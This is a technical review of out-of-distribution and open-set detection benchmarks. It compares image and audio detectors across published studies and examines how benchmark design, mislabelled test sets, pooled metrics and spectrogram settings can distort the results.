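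In the usual open-set test, researchers train a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and treat the other four as unknown. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, which repeats this for five splits and averages the results. There are 210 ways to choose the four unknown classes, and some must be much harder than others. For example, automobiles are hard to detect as unknown if the network was trained on trucks. In a variant called CIFAR+N, researchers train the network on four CIFAR-10 classes and use 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as the unknowns.

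In the usual OOD test on CIFAR-10, the network learns all ten classes, and the unknowns come from other datasets. *OpenOOD* takes its near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its far-OOD images come from the same four datasets it uses for CIFAR-100: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), Texture (5,640 textures) and Places365 (about 35,000 scenes).

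Holding out classes requires training a new network for every split, whereas researchers can test a single network trained on all ten classes against any number of unknown datasets. Adding a folder of spectrograms to those tests would take little extra work.

### One detector, several ranks

*OpenOOD* ran the same methods under both designs with a ResNet-18. The results are AUROCs in percent. "Held out" means that CIFAR-10 was split into six known and four unknown classes, and CIFAR-100 into 50 of each.

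| Detector | CIFAR-10, held out | Near | Far | CIFAR-100, held out | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.3 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Maximum logit | 84.8 | 86.1 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 78.6 |
| Energy | 84.9 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 82.7 | 71.3 | 68.0 |
| ODIN | 72.1 | 77.5 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.9 | 66.5 | 88.8 | 55.1 | 51.4 | 70.1 |
| ViM | 83.5 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 78.2 | 74.9 | 82.4 |
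| Nearest neighbour | 86.9 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 82.2 |

Mahalanobis distance's results change the most. It does worse than guessing on held-out CIFAR-10 classes but ties with the maximum logit on far-OOD data. ViM is slightly worse than MSP on held-out classes and about three points better on far-OOD data, so someone who used the open-set test to choose between them would pick MSP, which is weaker on digits and textures.

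*OpenOOD* concludes that the two designs largely agree, and cites nearest neighbour as a method that does well in both. This conclusion is fair for held-out classes and near-OOD data, which both consist of photographs of new objects, but it is less convincing for far-OOD data.

With CIFAR-100, the four scores computed from logits all do worse on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. MSP, for instance, separates CIFAR-100 photographs from other photographs of objects slightly better than from digits, clothing, textures and scenes. The three detectors that use feature vectors do better on far-OOD data. A spectrogram is further from a photograph than any of these pictures, but nothing in the table suggests that MSP would detect it more easily.

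Small differences here mean little because *OpenOOD* ran each method only once. Energy and the maximum logit both reach 82.7% on held-out CIFAR-100 classes but are about ten points apart on the other two tests. Their formulas are very similar, so this gap may be due more to the settings.

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) averaged five runs for each method and found a strong correlation between results under the two designs. The maximum logit and energy were usually near the top in both. One exception was GODIN, a version of ODIN that learns some of its settings. Its average AUROC on six other datasets was 97.21%, compared with 93.41% for MSP, but on held-out CIFAR-10 classes it scored 90.22%, below MSP's 91.78%.

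The effect of a change in training can also show up under only one test design. When Wang and colleagues added mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, energy's AUROC on held-out CIFAR-10 classes barely moved, from 92.52% to 92.79%. Its average on the six other datasets dropped from 94.53% to 83.48%, which a test using only held-out classes would have missed.

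Measurements inside the network may explain why the two kinds of unknown behave differently. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four main blocks of layers. Pictures of the six held-out classes produced activations like those of known images in the early blocks and differed only later, as expected, since they have the same colours and edges. Photographs of house numbers produced very different activations in the early blocks, but in later blocks their activations were more like those of known images.

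If spectrograms behave like house numbers, the network's early layers contain evidence that they are unusual, but much of it is lost before the feature vector, which most detectors use. A detector that also uses the early layers might catch them. Nobody seems to have measured this with spectrograms on a CIFAR network, although it needs no new training.

### Outliers for tuning and outliers for testing

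Many detectors have settings that someone must choose, and the choice often relies on examples of unknown inputs. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, objected to evaluations that use the same kind of unknown for tuning and testing, as Liang and colleagues had done with ODIN. Their own procedure needs three datasets. For MSP on CIFAR-10, it could run as follows:

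1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the MSP threshold that best separates CIFAR-10 photographs from one set of outliers, say random noise.
3. Keep that threshold and measure accuracy on an equal mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and a different set of outliers, say handwritten digits.
4. Repeat with the other combinations of datasets and average the accuracies.

Guessing gives 50%. Each method went through 308 such combinations, with datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet.

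The evaluation included a plain binary classifier, trained to tell the known data from the first set of outliers, to show what the older procedure conceals. The classifier was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third was 68%. It had learned features that distinguished one set of outliers, and another set need not share them. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. These figures aren't comparable with AUROCs because they also count errors from a badly placed threshold, which makes them closer to what a user would experience.

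In this comparison, a crude method that doesn't use the classifier did surprisingly well. It measures the distance between the raw pixels of an input and those of the nearest training image. On average it beat MSP, although its accuracy approached chance on large images. Raw pixels might be enough for a detector that only has to flag spectrograms, because that may not require recognizing what an image shows.

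Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, carried out a similar comparison on larger images. They trained one ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 classes from Places, a collection of scenes. Each network then faced three kinds of unknown: Gaussian noise, photographs from the other collection, and the held-out classes of its own collection. They expected these to be increasingly difficult. The AUROCs for ordinarily trained networks are:

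| Detector | ImageNet: noise | Other dataset | Held out | Places: noise | Other dataset | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| ODIN | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.889 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| OpenMax | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.625 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.886 | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

The "other dataset" columns use the same two datasets with their roles exchanged. ODIN is the best of the four methods when ImageNet is known and Places is unknown, but it does no better than guessing when Places is known and ImageNet is unknown. Whether ODIN can tell objects from scenes therefore depends on which of the two the network was trained on.

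MSP follows the expected order of difficulty, but Mahalanobis distance does not. With either network, it detects held-out classes better than photographs from the other collection. (The paper's conclusion says that performance generally falls as the unknown classes become less similar to the known ones. This is probably a slip, since most of the results go the other way.)

The noise results deserve some scepticism because Roady and colleagues also tuned the detectors on Gaussian noise. This was a sensible way to avoid favouring either photograph collection, but it means ODIN's perfect score was on the kind of input it had been tuned on.

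Wang and colleagues noticed a related effect when they trained networks with extra unknown pictures. For CIFAR-10 networks, the average AUROC of MSP on other datasets rose to 98.57%. In their large-scale tests with the maximum logit, extra pictures from Places lowered the overall average from 82.71% to 78.88%. They attribute the difference to the extra pictures in the CIFAR experiments resembling the test pictures.

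### Whether an accurate classifier is a safer one

The Places network had an accuracy of only 55%, against 78% for the ImageNet network, and Roady and colleagues attribute the weak results of MSP and ODIN with Places to this difference. If detection improves with accuracy, training a better classifier could also improve the detector. Vaze and colleagues found good evidence for this relationship with held-out classes. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC on unknown ones was 0.95.

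The relation between a network's classification accuracy and its ability to detect unknowns weakens as the unknowns become less similar to the known classes. For ImageNet networks of many designs, Vaze and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to known ones, and 0.63 when they were more distant. Among five ResNets of different depths, the correlation was almost perfect in both cases. Shafaei and colleagues took their outliers from other datasets and found that MSP and ODIN both worked better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 classified images more accurately on average. On large datasets, Wang and colleagues report an inverse relation across training methods.

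High accuracy on photographs is therefore weak reassurance about sound. It does seem to help a network notice a new kind of truck.

### Known objects among the unknown pictures

The audits above take it for granted that the unknown pictures are really unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for ImageNet before building their own test collection. They looked through 400 random pictures from each of twelve test sets and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

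| Test set | Pictures with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6% |
| 360 classes from an older ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some mistakes were in the labels. For example, the Places set contains hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, a known object happened to be in the picture, such as an aeroplane in the sky. Vaze and colleagues designed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to define more clearly what counts as a new class. Bendale and Boult used the 360 older classes to test OpenMax, so about a quarter of the "unknown" photographs in that experiment may have shown something known.

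These errors set a minimum false-positive rate. Suppose a detector rejects every picture in the Places set without a known object and accepts 95% of those with one. It accepts 0.595 × 95%, or about 57%, of the whole set, and the benchmark counts all of these as mistakes. In practice the minimum is probably lower, because many of the known objects are small or in the background.

The errors also favour weaker networks. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised oranges in the background, which the benchmark counts as a failure. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted the picture as correctly rejected. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty pictures from the Species set, the transformer's false-positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance,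 the better detector.

The figures apply to ImageNet, and a test set with no errors for one list of classes can have many for another. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so there are fewer chances for overlap, but *OpenOOD* still found and removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images that belonged to those classes. It also removed 2,502 that belonged to CIFAR-100 classes.

Spectrograms would not have this problem, since none of them shows a hayfield or an orange. Comparing the two could therefore mislead. If a detector accepts 60% of the uncleaned Places pictures and 30% of a set of spectrograms, the spectrograms look easier to detect, but the detector may have been right about most of the Places pictures it accepted.

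### New objects and new styles

Most other datasets combine a semantic shift with a covariate shift, since their pictures show new objects in a different style. According to Wang and colleagues, Faruk Ahmed and Aaron Courville addressed this in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (2020) with artificial datasets that separate the two shifts, although they were mainly interested in making networks robust to changes other than class.

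Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to isolate new objects on a larger scale. They started from ImageNet-21K because its pictures were collected in the same way as those in the standard thousand classes, so the style would match. They removed those thousand classes and every category broader or narrower than them. They also removed all living things, because the labels there are inconsistent ("herbivore", for example, is not listed as a broader category of "cattle"). They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six checking for mislabelled pictures, which left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

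They compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table below shows how well some of these detectors separate known from unknown images, as AUROCs in percent. In the first two columns, the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. The unknown images come from OpenImage-O, an earlier hand-checked set from a different source, in the first column and from ImageNet-OOD in the second. In the last column, the known images come from ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, and the unknown images are again from ImageNet-OOD.

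| Detector | Photographs vs OpenImage-O | Photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

ASH-B, which removes many of an image's activations before scoring it, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats MSP by even one point. Much of the apparent progress thus came from detecting differences in style. The last column shows the same tendency, with all values below 50%. This means that the detectors tend to rate a drawing of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one, although MSP is the least affected.

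Yang and colleagues regard this sensitivity to style as a fault, and it is one when the goal is to find new classes of object. It could be an advantage for detecting spectrograms, because they differ from photographs in style more than drawings do. The detectors that perform poorly on ImageNet-OOD might therefore be the more useful ones for sound.

Another of their experiments, which applied the detectors to five networks with random weights, makes this less certain. The detectors consistently rated blurred pictures as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy pictures and ImageNet-R as more familiar. An untrained network has no known classes, so its scores should not favour any kind of picture. Simple pixel statistics can therefore shift a score in either direction before the network has learned anything. A spectrogram has unusual pixel statistics, and it isn't obvious whether they would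 make a detector rate it as more or less familiar.

### Results across networks and training methods

More recently, researchers have mostly stopped looking for a single best detector. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They used three training methods, which differ in how the network learns to express confidence, and looked for the groups of detectors whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best detector.

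They also measured how far each unknown dataset was from the known data, instead of using the usual division into near and far. They used CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions, to convert each dataset into feature vectors, then applied four distance measures to sort the unknown datasets into near, middle and far. House numbers are middle for the CIFAR datasets but far for TinyImageNet, so an unknown dataset's category can depend on which dataset is known. The method could place a set of spectrograms on the same scale, although a large CLIP distance would not guarantee that a different network could distinguish them from the known data.

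With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD data. Scores based on the geometry of the features, such as NNGuide and CTM (the cosine method of Nguyen and colleagues), became more competitive as the unknowns became more distant. This is some of the better evidence for cosine on very unfamiliar inputs, though the inputs were all images. With transformers, most of the leading detectors worked like ViM.

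Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect these differences to neural collapse, in which a well-trained classifier's feature vectors tend to cluster tightly around their class means and the means tend to spread out evenly. Cosine and other scores that compare an input with class means work better when this has happened. The degree of collapse can be measured on the training data alone, so they used it to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network without any unknown examples. They fitted the predictor on one kind of convolutional network, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

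That is a useful result for someone who cannot collect examples of every strange input. The shortlist is still based on past performance on pictures, so it could be wrong if audio disturbs the features in a way that no picture does. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training and found that no detector was best for all of them.

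### How a pooled figure hides a failure

Adding spectrograms to an existing benchmark would not be enough if the researchers then reported one figure for everything. Suppose they test a detector on 10,000 unknown pictures and 500 spectrograms, and at the usual threshold it rejects every picture and accepts every spectrogram:

| Source | Inputs | Accepted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object | 4,000 | 0 | 0% |
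| Textures | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Spectrograms | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| All together | 10,500 | 500 | 4.8% |

A pooled rate of 4.8% would be excellent on any benchmark described here, but the row for spectrograms shows that the detector is useless against sound.

AUROC has the same weakness. The pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each source, weighted by the number of inputs from that source. If the AUROC is 0.99 for 10,000 pictures and 0.20 for 500 spectrograms, the pooled value is (10,000 × 0.99 + 500 × 0.20) / 10,500, or about 0.95.

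The failure can also stay hidden under the other definition of FPR95, where the threshold must reject 95% of the unknown inputs. That means rejecting 9,975 of the 10,500 inputs, which the detector can do by rejecting pictures alone. Including the spectrograms makes the threshold somewhat stricter, because without them the detector would have to reject only 9,500 pictures. But the reported figure can still look excellent while the detector accepts every spectrogram.

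Averaging the sources with equal weight is better than pooling their images. In this example it gives an FPR95 of 25%, which would at least prompt someone to check each source's result. *OpenOOD* reports average AUROCs in its main table and the results for each dataset in a separate spreadsheet. If it pooled its far-OOD images instead, scenes would count about six times as much as textures because Places365 has more images.

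Even a separate row for spectrograms can hide differences between kinds of recording. A detector might accept silent recordings and reject speech, much as some detectors in the NINCO unit tests accepted every black image and almost no coloured ones. If 25 of the 500 spectrograms were silent and the detector accepted only those, the row would show an acceptance rate of 5%. Separate rates for silence, speech, music and machine noise would show that the detector fails on silence, provided that each group contains enough independent recordings. Five hundred clips cut from one long recording of a fan would provide little more evidence than a single clip.

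## Experiments with classifiers trained on spectrogram audio

Researchers who test detectors on audio usually start from a classifier trained on audio. The network learns spoken words, coughs or city noise from spectrograms, and the detector has to reject spectrograms of other sounds. This differs from giving a spectrogram to a photograph classifier, which has learned nothing about sound. The audio experiments can still show which findings from photographs hold for spectrograms.

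### One method on photographs and spoken words

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, Shalev, Adi and Keshet tested one method on both CIFAR photographs and spectrograms of speech. Their networks output word embeddings instead of one logit per class. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with related meanings have similar lists. Each label has five embeddings, built with different methods or from different collections of text. For a photograph of a truck, the network should output all five embeddings of the word "truck". It has one large shared network that feeds five small branches, one per embedding.

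If branch k outputs the vector fₖ and the correct embedding is eₖ, the training loss is a sum of cosine distances, each halved so that it runs from 0 to 1:

L = ½(1 − cos(f₁, e₁)) + … + ½(1 − cos(f₅, e₅))

A new input gets the label whose embeddings have the smallest total distance from the outputs. To detect unknown inputs, however, the system uses the lengths of the outputs:

S = ‖f₁‖² + … + ‖f₅‖²

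It rejects an input if S is below a threshold. With a single branch, the outputs (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) would get the same label and the same loss. But S would be 25 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so only the second would look unfamiliar.

The loss doesn't reward long outputs, so it isn't obvious that length should help detect unknown inputs. Shalev and colleagues chose it partly because they saw that wrongly classified inputs had much shorter outputs than correctly classified ones, and that unknown inputs behaved similarly. This fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs activate a network weakly. The study supports length as a detection score but provides no evidence for cosine distance, which none of the compared detectors uses for that purpose.

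For speech, they trained a LeNet on 23 words and used seven others as unknowns: "bed", "down", "eight", "five", "four", "wow" and "zero". For photographs, they took the unknowns from other datasets, including house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (LSUN). Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent:

| Known → unknown | MSP | ODIN | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 words → 7 words | 77.5 / 82.7 | 71.0 / 85.5 | 69.2 / 86.9 |
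| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 7.2 / 97.2 | 5.0 / 98.7 | 4.1 / 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 50.3 / 91.3 | 41.8 / 90.4 | 23.0 / 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 58.8 / 87.8 | 54.9 / 85.6 | 45.3 / 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 87.9 / 74.1 | 76.6 / 79.9 | 60.1 / 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 → LSUN | 80.4 / 78.0 | 79.9 / 78.9 | 80.9 / 76.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 77.2 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 77.0 / 77.7 |

On speech, the new score still accepts more than two thirds of the unknown words. It is only slightly better than ODIN, whose settings the researchers tuned separately for each test. Using three embeddings instead of five gives 67.5%, so the extra two don't help here.

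The speech and image tests differ in several ways, so their results don't show that sound is harder than photographs. The unknown words are held-out classes from the same collection as the known ones, while the image tests mostly use other datasets. The speech network is also much smaller. In addition, things with related meanings often look alike, as cars and trucks do, but words with related meanings rarely sound alike. For example, "cat" and "dog" have similar embeddings but very different spectrograms. This may be why the method helps less on speech than on CIFAR-10, although it still raised classification accuracy on the spoken words from 90.3% to 91.1%.

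Shalev and colleagues blame the two weak CIFAR-100 results on shared classes. The network labelled 56% of LSUN's bedroom images "bed", for instance, which is arguably correct. The speech test avoids this problem because no recording of "five" contains a known word.

### Nearest neighbours among sounds

Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, covered a wider range of sounds. They trained one MobileNet on 31 English keywords and another on six kinds of vocal sound, such as coughing and sneezing. Their detector scales every feature vector to length one and measures its distance to the 5th-closest training example for keywords, or the 100th-closest for vocal sounds. This scaling makes it in effect a test of cosine distance on audio.

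The table again gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent:

| Unknown sounds | Vocal sounds known: MSP | Nearest neighbour | Keywords known: MSP | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English keywords | 82.4 / 76.4 | 53.7 / 89.6 | – | – |
| Vocal sounds | – | – | 36.2 / 95.5 | 4.7 / 98.8 |
| Spanish keywords | 81.6 / 76.9 | 46.2 / 90.9 | 67.3 / 87.8 | 39.4 / 93.1 |
| Speech Commands | 79.6 / 78.6 | 49.0 / 91.5 | 73.0 / 76.1 | 52.3 / 84.1 |
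| Fluent Speech (spoken requests) | 57.6 / 90.5 | 42.1 / 93.7 | 42.8 / 94.4 | 7.6 / 98.3 |
| Voxforge (six languages) | 39.8 / 94.2 | 39.4 / 94.3 | 31.2 / 95.9 | 2.7 / 98.9 |
| CREMA-D (acted emotions) | 51.7 / 91.6 | 28.3 / 95.5 | 31.2 / 95.8 | 2.6 / 99.3 |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 58.3 / 85.5 | 49.0 / 91.3 | 34.0 / 95.9 | 9.8 / 98.6 |
| Average | 64.4 / 84.9 | 43.9 / 92.4 | 45.1 / 91.6 | 17.0 / 95.9 |

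Nearest neighbour has the best averages, but its lead varies with the known sounds. When the known sounds are keywords, ODIN's average FPR95 is 20.0%, only three points higher than nearest neighbour's, and ODIN does better on several of the test sets. When they are vocal sounds, ODIN's average is 64.0%, hardly better than MSP's.

Nearest neighbour's lead also depends on the network. When Bukhsh and Saeed replaced MobileNet with EfficientNet-B0, MSP's average on vocal sounds fell from 64.4% to 35.9%. ODIN's fell to 16.8%, almost the same as nearest neighbour's 16.7%. The 17-point improvement in the paper's abstract therefore comes from one combination of network and training data.

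The paper attributes the difficult cases to similarity between tasks, since a keyword network performs worst on other keyword collections. But some of those recordings may contain words the network was trained to recognize. The paper doesn't say whether the keyword list shares words with Speech Commands, and if it does, the network would be marked wrong for correctly accepting them. ESC-50 has a similar problem because its 50 classes include coughing and sneezing, which the vocal-sound network was trained to recognize.

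The vocal-sound network also does worst on single words, which task similarity doesn't explain. MSP accepts about 80% of them, compared with 40–58% of the longer speech recordings. The network may be responding to the pattern of a short burst of sound surrounded by silence, which coughs and isolated words share. Bukhsh and Saeed mention that their datasets differ in clip length but didn't test its effect.

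### City noise, music and machines

The DCASE 2019 challenge, an annual competition in sound recognition, included an open-set task with ten known scenes, such as parks, trams and shopping malls. The task's score was the average of the accuracy on known scenes and the accuracy on unknown scenes. The official baseline scored 47.6%, below the 50% that a system would get by labeling every recording "unknown" (0% on known scenes and 100% on unknown ones).

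Wilkinghoff and Kurth (2019), in *Open-Set Acoustic Scene Classification with Deep Convolutional Autoencoders*, came third with 62.1%. For each known scene, they trained a separate autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. They expected each one to reconstruct other scenes badly, since metro recordings, for example, rarely contain birdsong. A small statistical model then turned the reconstruction errors into a decision. The winning system scored 67.4%, rejecting 81.8% of unknown scenes but labelling only 53.1% of known ones correctly. Another system rejected 86.9% of unknown scenes but labelled only 35.7% of known ones correctly, so a high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a system works well.

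*Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) compared three methods on the challenge's development data. All three used the same small classifier, which was 71.5% accurate on known scenes when it rejected nothing.

| Method | Known scenes correct | Unknown scenes rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, threshold 0.5 | 63.8% | 35.9% | 68.7% |
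| MSP, threshold 0.7 | 45.8% | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| OpenMax | 46.7% | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Autoencoder | 60.2% | 70.4% | 85.5% |

OpenMax has a slightly higher AUROC than MSP, but at almost the same accuracy on known scenes, its rejection rate for unknown scenes is 15 points lower. Which method does better probably depends on how strict the threshold is. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 88.95% for OpenMax on CIFAR-10 across six unknown image datasets, 18 points higher than on the audio scenes. This gap may have little to do with sound, since the scene classifier was weak and the unknown scenes resembled the known ones.

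The autoencoder receives a label along with the spectrogram. It learns to reconstruct the spectrogram when the label is right and to output zeros when the label is wrong. The paper describes these zeros as silence, but the inputs are standardised, so zero stands for the average energy in each frequency band. An unknown recording close to that average could therefore have a low reconstruction error even when the autoencoder outputs zeros, and be mistaken for a known class.

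*Open Set Recognition for Music Genre Classification* (2022) compares a softmax threshold with OpenMax on two music collections, GTZAN and the larger Free Music Archive (FMA). The last three columns include all test songs, and the system is counted as correct on a song of an unknown genre only if it rejects the song.

| Collection | Known genres only | No rejection | Softmax threshold | OpenMax |
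|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN | 82.9% | 41.7% | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| FMA, first choice of known genres | 60.9% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| FMA, second choice | 71.7% | 43.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| FMA, second choice, more songs | 71.8% | 34.3% | 62.2% | 63.5% |

The second choice moved loosely defined genres such as pop and experimental music to the unknown side, which the paper says partly explains the higher accuracy. But the proportion of known songs also changed. Without rejection, the classifier mislabels every song of an unknown genre, so dividing the second column by the first gives the share of known songs, about 91% for the first choice and 60% for the second. The first test had so few unknown songs that rejection could hardly have improved the result.

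In the largest test, OpenMax rejected 62.7% of songs from unknown genres, but the system recognised no songs from blues or country, two of the known genres. The figures are probably optimistic, because the reported best threshold appears to come from the test songs. The validation songs all came from known genres, so they can't be used to find the threshold that best rejects unknown ones.

More recent audio results often appear as side experiments in papers about other data. *AP-OOD*, a 2026 paper mainly about text, includes the test with seven known and eight unknown kinds of machine. The classifier was 97.6% accurate, yet MSP accepted 36.4% of the unknown machines. The new method lowered this to 22.4% by changing how the network combines features from different parts of the spectrogram. Plain averaging can hide differences. If the parts of a known sound have features (1, 1) and (−1, −1),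 and those of an unknown sound have (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both sounds average to (0, 0). *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a training method for image classifiers to Kinetics-Sound, an audio dataset. FPR95 fell from 76.95% but remained high at 69.20%.

Other audio researchers have turned to related tasks. *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* (2026) aims to locate unknown sounds in a recording and later learn them as new classes. In *Clustering and novel class recognition*, Kather, Ghani and Stowell (2025) used clustering and nearest neighbours to compare the feature vectors of 15 networks for animal sounds, so the comparison was not limited to species in the networks' training data.

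### What the spectrogram settings change

Unlike a photograph, whose pixels are already fixed, a spectrogram depends on chosen settings. One of these, the window length, affects which patterns appear. A voice with a pitch of 100 Hz has overtones 100 Hz apart. A 50-millisecond window measures frequencies every 20 Hz, so the overtones appear as horizontal stripes. A 5-millisecond window measures only every 200 Hz, so those stripes merge, but if the steps between windows are short enough, the separate pulses of the voice appear as vertical stripes. Some detectors for photograph classifiers fail on stripes, so the window length could affect whether they flag speech as out-of-distribution.

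The overtones of a steady note appear as horizontal stripes, which are evenly spaced on a linear frequency scale but get closer together at higher frequencies on the mel scale.

Normalisation can change how silence looks. Wilkinghoff and Kurth scale each recording by its loudest point before computing the spectrogram. If a nearly silent recording peaks at a thousandth of full scale, this raises its faint hiss by 60 decibels. The same silent room could therefore produce a black spectrogram without scaling and a textured one with it. Standardising each frequency band with statistics from the training data can also exaggerate small differences. If a band has a standard deviation of 2 decibels across the training recordings and a new microphone records 10 decibels less in that band, the new values are five standard deviations below average.

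Resizing a spectrogram changes its time scale. In a spectrogram shrunk to 32 columns, each column covers about 31 milliseconds of a one-second word but 312 milliseconds of a ten-second recording, so a column in the longer recording can blend a whole syllable or more.

Zero-padding, which fills short recordings with a constant value, can make different sounds look alike. Shalev and colleagues padded their spectrograms to 160 by 101. For a more extreme example, suppose one-second words fill a quarter of a four-second frame, and the network averages its features over time. Let the features of a known word, an unknown word and the padding be perpendicular vectors a, b and p, each of length one. The averages are ¼a + ¾p and ¼b + ¾p, and their cosine is

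(9/16) / (1/16 + 9/16) = 0.9

Without padding it would be 0. Centring the vectors first would remove much of this shared part.

Published audio settings don't always match the published spectrogram sizes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe ten-second recordings at 48 kHz, but their spectrograms' 862 columns fit steps of 512 samples at 44.1 kHz. Wilkinghoff and Kurth's spectrograms have 442 columns with steps of 500 samples, which implies a rate of about 22 kHz. Their frequency bands extend to 16 kHz, but audio at that rate contains no sound above 11 kHz, so about a tenth of the bands would be empty.

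*Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026), a review, lists the spectrogram size, sampling rate and frequency scale of several methods for detecting abnormal sounds. None of the detection experiments above varies one such setting while keeping the network and detector the same, so these effects are inferred from arithmetic, not from measured detection rates. Wilkinghoff and Kurth came closest to measuring them. They added versions of the spectrogram that separate steady tones from sharp beats, but they also changed the number of networks. Accuracy on unknown scenes rose from 69.7% to 75.2%, while accuracy on known ones fell from 54.0% to 48.9%.

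### Telling recordings apart instead of sounds

If known and unknown sounds come from different collections, a detector can separate them by differences in recording or storage. Suppose all known clips last one second, all unknown clips last four, and software pads the short ones to four seconds. A score that counts blank spectrogram columns would have an AUROC of 1, but it would fail to detect an unknown sound that lasted one second.

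| Possible clue | Where it could matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length and padding | Bukhsh and Saeed: one-second keywords against vocal sounds of varying length | They mention the difference but don't isolate its effect |
| Silence around a sound | Single words given to the vocal-sound network | The results fit this explanation, but nobody tested it |
| Recording device | Scene recordings from two collections | Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn about it but don't measure it |
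| Sampling rate | Collections with different upper frequency limits | Follows from arithmetic; no measurement |

*Scalable Keyword Spotting via Modular Network Expansion* (2026) takes its keywords from Speech Commands but sets the false-alarm rate using speech from Mozilla Common Voice. This was meant to give a less biased sample of other speech, which is a reasonable aim. But differences in microphones or background noise could make the two datasets easier to separate than keywords and other speech would be in one user's home.

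Some designs remove such clues. The DCASE open-set task used the same recording device and ten-second clips throughout. The held-out words in the experiment by Shalev and colleagues come from the same collection as the known ones. Naranjo-Alcazar, Perez-Castanos and colleagues (2020), in *An Open-Set Recognition and Few-Shot Learning Dataset for Audio Event Classification*, provide 1,360 household sounds, all four seconds long and sampled at 16 kHz. They describe the difficulty of a test by its openness:

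O = 1 − √(2T / (T + E))

where T is the number of classes in training and E the number in testing. With three kinds of alarm in training and ten additional unwanted sounds in testing, T is 3, E is 13 and O is 0.39. Openness only counts classes, so it would stay at 0.39 if the ten unwanted sounds were ten very similar alarms, although the test would be much harder.

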